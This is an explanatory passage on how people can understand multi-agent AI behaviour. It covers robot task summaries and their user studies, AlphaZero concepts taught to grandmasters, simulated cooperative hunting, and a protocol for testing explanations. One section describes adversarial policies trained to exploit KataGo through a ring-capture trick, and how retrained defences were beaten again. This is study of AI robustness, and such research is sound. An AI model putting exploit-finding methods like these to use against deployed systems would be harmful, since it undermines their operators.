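- "When do robots 1 and 2 rescue the victim?" Someone first lists the conditions that might matter. The program compares the points where the two robots complete the rescue with all other points, and finds the shortest yes-or-no rule that separates them. A template turns the rule into sentences, for example that robot 1 must clear the obstacle and that robot 3 may need to check the stairs. "May" marks a condition whose order relative to the rescue is unknown.
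- "Why don't they rescue the victim when only the fire is out?" The program compares this situation with successful rescues and lists what is missing.
- "What do the robots do after checking the stairs?" The program lists the tasks that directly follow and, separately, those that might.

The word "must" is stronger than the evidence. The answer will present clearing the obstacle as a requirement even if the robots always clear it first only because it is closer to where they start. An investigator could test this by moving the obstacle further away and seeing whether the robots then rescue the victim first.

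The summaries are also less compact than they look. With nine robots and seven tasks, a diagram has about eight nodes, compared with 534 for a method that draws a separate graph for each robot. But each diagram covers only one episode, while the graphs cover 100, and each of those 100 episodes produced a different diagram. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the "When" answers contained 153 conditions, all worded with "may". Hardly anyone could use such answers, although they are accurate about what is unknown.

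### What the user studies measured

Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people, mostly in their early twenties, recruited through university mailing lists. After a short tutorial, each person answered questions such as whether one task must always come before another. They answered six questions with the new summaries and six with the separate graphs, and the order of the two methods varied between people. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with the graphs.

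The participants also rated each method for qualities such as understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness. Of seven ratings, only completeness was significantly higher for the new summaries. If the ratings were independent, at least one such difference would appear by luck about 30% of the time. The participants already knew their scores when they gave these ratings, yet even those who had done better with the summaries didn't clearly prefer them. Boggess and colleagues suggest the graphs looked familiar because they resembled flowcharts.

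In the second study, 21 people answered questions using explanations that covered "When", "Why not" and "What" queries about four robots with four tasks. The study compared the new explanations with those from an earlier method for single agents, which explained each robot separately and merged the results. With the new explanations, people answered more questions correctly for all three types of query, and they rated these explanations higher on all seven qualities. They took no longer to answer, even though the new explanations included more uncertainty.

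Some of these questions tested reading more than understanding. For example, one question asked people to select every task that could follow checking the stairs, and the explanation they had read listed two tasks that would follow and one that might. The comparison explanations left out tasks that might follow, so their readers had little chance of getting such a question fully right. The "Why not" questions were a better test because people read why a robot had failed on one map, then predicted whether it would succeed on another.

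Neither study included people who received no explanation. The separate graphs could have been worse than no explanation, since they highlighted each robot's most likely sequence even if those sequences rarely occurred together. The results therefore show that the new explanations worked better than the old ones, but not how much the new ones improve on watching the robots without an explanation.

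Satisfaction and correct prediction went together in the second study but not in the first, so neither is a reliable measure of the other. The Diplomacy experts made the opposite mistake when they gave high helpfulness ratings to descriptions that mostly failed in a practical test. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* criticises the field for relying on user studies without shared measures. It proposes measures that need no participants, such as how well extracted rules match the agent's actions. These measures make explanations easier to compare, but they can't show whether anyone understands the rules.

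### Why group behaviour is hard to follow

Group behaviour is hard to understand partly because agents can combine their actions in so many ways. Five agents with ten actions each have 10⁵ = 100,000 joint actions at every step, and ten billion sequences of two steps. Task summaries avoid most of this problem by treating hundreds of moves as one event, but they can hide coordination within a task, such as which of two robots goes through a doorway first.

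Some behaviour is also arbitrary. In Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, one simulated predator often waited near the top or bottom centre of a square arena while its partner chased the prey. Nothing in the arena or the reward seems to favour those places over the left and right centre. The choice may be a convention the predators settled on in training, like driving on one side of the road. Someone who expects every habit to have a purpose may invent one for this habit. Retraining from other random starts would help test this, because if the choice is a convention, some teams should wait at the left and right instead.

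The causes of an agent's behaviour can be spread over several agents and a long time. In the clean-up game, one agent found apples because another had cleaned the river earlier. Someone who watched only the first agent, or only the moment when it began to eat, would miss the reason for its route.

The last difficulty is that people may have no words for what the agents are doing. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble ideas people already have, so a new idea can sound familiar. They tried to teach such ideas without describing them.

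### Teaching chess ideas by example

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself, without studying human games. It chooses moves by searching possible continuations with a neural network. Schut and colleagues compared continuations that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones from the same search. They looked for a list of weights that made the weighted sum of the network's activity at least as high at every step of the better continuation as at the same step of the worse one. For instance, if two neurons have activity (3, 7) in the better line and (4, 2) in the worse one, the weights (0, 1) give scores of 7 and 2. The researchers favoured lists with few non-zero weights and treated each list as a possible concept. They also concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move.

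To find which candidate concepts could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested it on new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both stages.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts, with each grandmaster studying three or four. They first attempted a set of puzzles without help. Next, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but received no names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

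All four improved. Three of them went from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. They did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position enough for White to sacrifice the queen later, which justifies a detour that looks like a waste of time. Each part of this plan has precedents in human chess, but Schut and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what this puzzle had in common with others based on the same concept.

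The study had no control group, so the grandmasters might have improved because seeing several surprising solutions encouraged them to look for surprising moves in general, although top players do this anyway. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, but it is less certain than the reported standard error of 0.12 implies. If each concept is one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The improvement is still unlikely to be pure luck, but four people are too few to show how often such teaching works.

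The results suggest that people can learn a strategy even if they have no word for it. However, the learners were among the best chess players in the world, and they learned to find the program's moves, which is not the same as knowing why the program selects them.

### Teamwork from simple rules

People can also overestimate how complicated a behaviour is. When lions or chimpanzees hunt together, with some chasing the prey and others blocking its escape, observers have often assumed that each animal must understand what its partners intend. Tsutsui and colleagues tested whether simulated predators could learn to hunt this way without any mechanism for modelling their partners' minds.

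They trained one, two or three predators to catch a single prey. Each agent had its own network and learned independently. A capture earned 1 point, which went either to every predator or only to the one that made the catch. Predators that were as fast as the prey almost always succeeded alone, so they had little reason to cooperate. Predators with 80% of the prey's acceleration rarely succeeded alone.

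If a lone predator caught the prey in 20% of hunts, two working independently should succeed in 1 − 0.8² = 36%. The slower pairs that shared the reward succeeded much more often than this kind of calculation predicts, and their members took different roles. One predator's usual positions had a correlation of 0.65 with the prey's, while the other's had a correlation of only 0.01. In pairs that did not share the reward, both predators mostly followed the prey, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.78.

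Tsutsui and colleagues then examined the networks. When the predators shared the reward, the networks' internal activity was organised largely by how far each predator was from the prey. This was only a correlation, so the researchers also wrote rules by hand. Under these rules, the predator nearer the prey chases it. If predator 2 is further away, it goes to the top or bottom centre and waits. If predator 1 is further away, it either approaches or takes a short cut, depending on how close its partner is to the prey. Predators that followed these rules moved much like the trained ones.

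This shows that simple rules are enough to produce the hunting, but not that the networks use those rules. The full version also has separate instructions for avoiding the edges and matching the prey's direction. The researchers took the waiting places from the trained predators, so the rules don't explain why the predators wait there. But a person could learn the main idea in a minute, and it requires no claims about what either predator believes. The agent response map led to a similarly simple account of the herding prey.

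The predators also hunted successfully when ten people took turns controlling the prey with a joystick. However, the situations were quite different from those in training, and a lone predator sometimes stayed in one place. Someone who had learned the rules only from the original hunts would probably not have predicted that.

### A weakness that experts had missed

The game of Go provides the best evidence that people can study a program for years and still not know how it fails. Players take turns placing stones on a board and capture a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo.

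The attacker started with a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with an early checkpoint. It could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but could not inspect the weights. After training with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour.

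Even amateurs could beat the attacker. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The problem had been developing for much longer, so someone who examined only the last few moves would have missed the cause.

Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. People could understand it once it was known, however. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A professional given that head start would normally be almost certain to win.

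People could therefore understand how to exploit the weakness once it was found, even though they had not foreseen it. But knowing how to exploit it doesn't explain why it exists. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity for a ring with its activity for an almost identical group that did not form one. They found clear differences in a few parts of one layer, but these did not fully explain the mistake.

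KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence. They also tried nine rounds in which KataGo learned to resist the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The table gives results from both studies:

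| KataGo's defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice with rings, May 2023 version | Altered ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice with rings, December 2023 version | Altered ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings, December 2023 version | Luring KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
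| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a new attacker | 512 | 81% |

The defences gave partial protection. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat almost all the earlier attackers, and it was harder to exploit when it searched more. But training the new attacker in the last row took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, and it had the same weakness. None of the defences tested in that 2024 study withstood a newly trained attacker.

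These results also show how easily a reasonable explanation can fail. The retrained KataGo had learned to protect only rings of certain shapes, but someone who watched it defeat the original attacker might well conclude that it had learned to protect rings in general. To people, the attacks differed only subtly and were about equally hard to stop, so a person choosing test cases could easily have overlooked the differences.

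### A protocol for testing people

An explanation should therefore face a test on situations that could prove it wrong. Suppose an investigator wants to test this explanation of the hunting team: "The nearer predator chases, and the other waits at the top or bottom." A short protocol would be:

1. Choose situations that played no part in constructing the explanation, such as new starting positions, a faster prey or a prey under human control. Before running them, write down what the explanation implies for each. If it implies nothing definite, make it more precise.
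2. Divide the participants into two groups at random. Let both watch the same recordings for the same length of time, but give the explanation to only one group.
3. Stop each new episode before the important moment and ask what each predator will do next. Record the answer and the person's confidence before showing any outcome. Hold back all the outcomes until the end, because people could otherwise learn from them and not from the explanation.
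4. Include episodes in which the team fails, and ask whether the predators will catch the prey and what will go wrong if they don't. Offer "can't tell" as an answer, and count it as correct where the explanation doesn't settle the question.
5. Ask how satisfied people are before telling them their scores, and report satisfaction separately from accuracy.

A person who always gives the most common answer can score well without understanding anything, so the investigator should use equal numbers of episodes in which predator 2 waits and in which it chases, or report a separate score for each kind. To find failures for the fourth step, the investigator can train a new prey against fixed copies of the predators, much as Wang and colleagues trained an opponent against KataGo.

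The number of participants needed depends on how large a difference the investigator needs to detect. In the study of task summaries, people's scores had a standard deviation of up to 17 percentage points. With that much variation, about 12 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same probability would take nearly 50 people per group.

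The participants should resemble the people who will use the explanation. World champions can learn a chess idea from a few examples, but a warehouse supervisor may need a diagram or a short decision tree to predict what a team of robots will do. If participants given the explanation do better on ordinary episodes but no better on failures, they have learned how the team usually behaves, but they should not yet rely on the explanation to decide where the team is safe to use.
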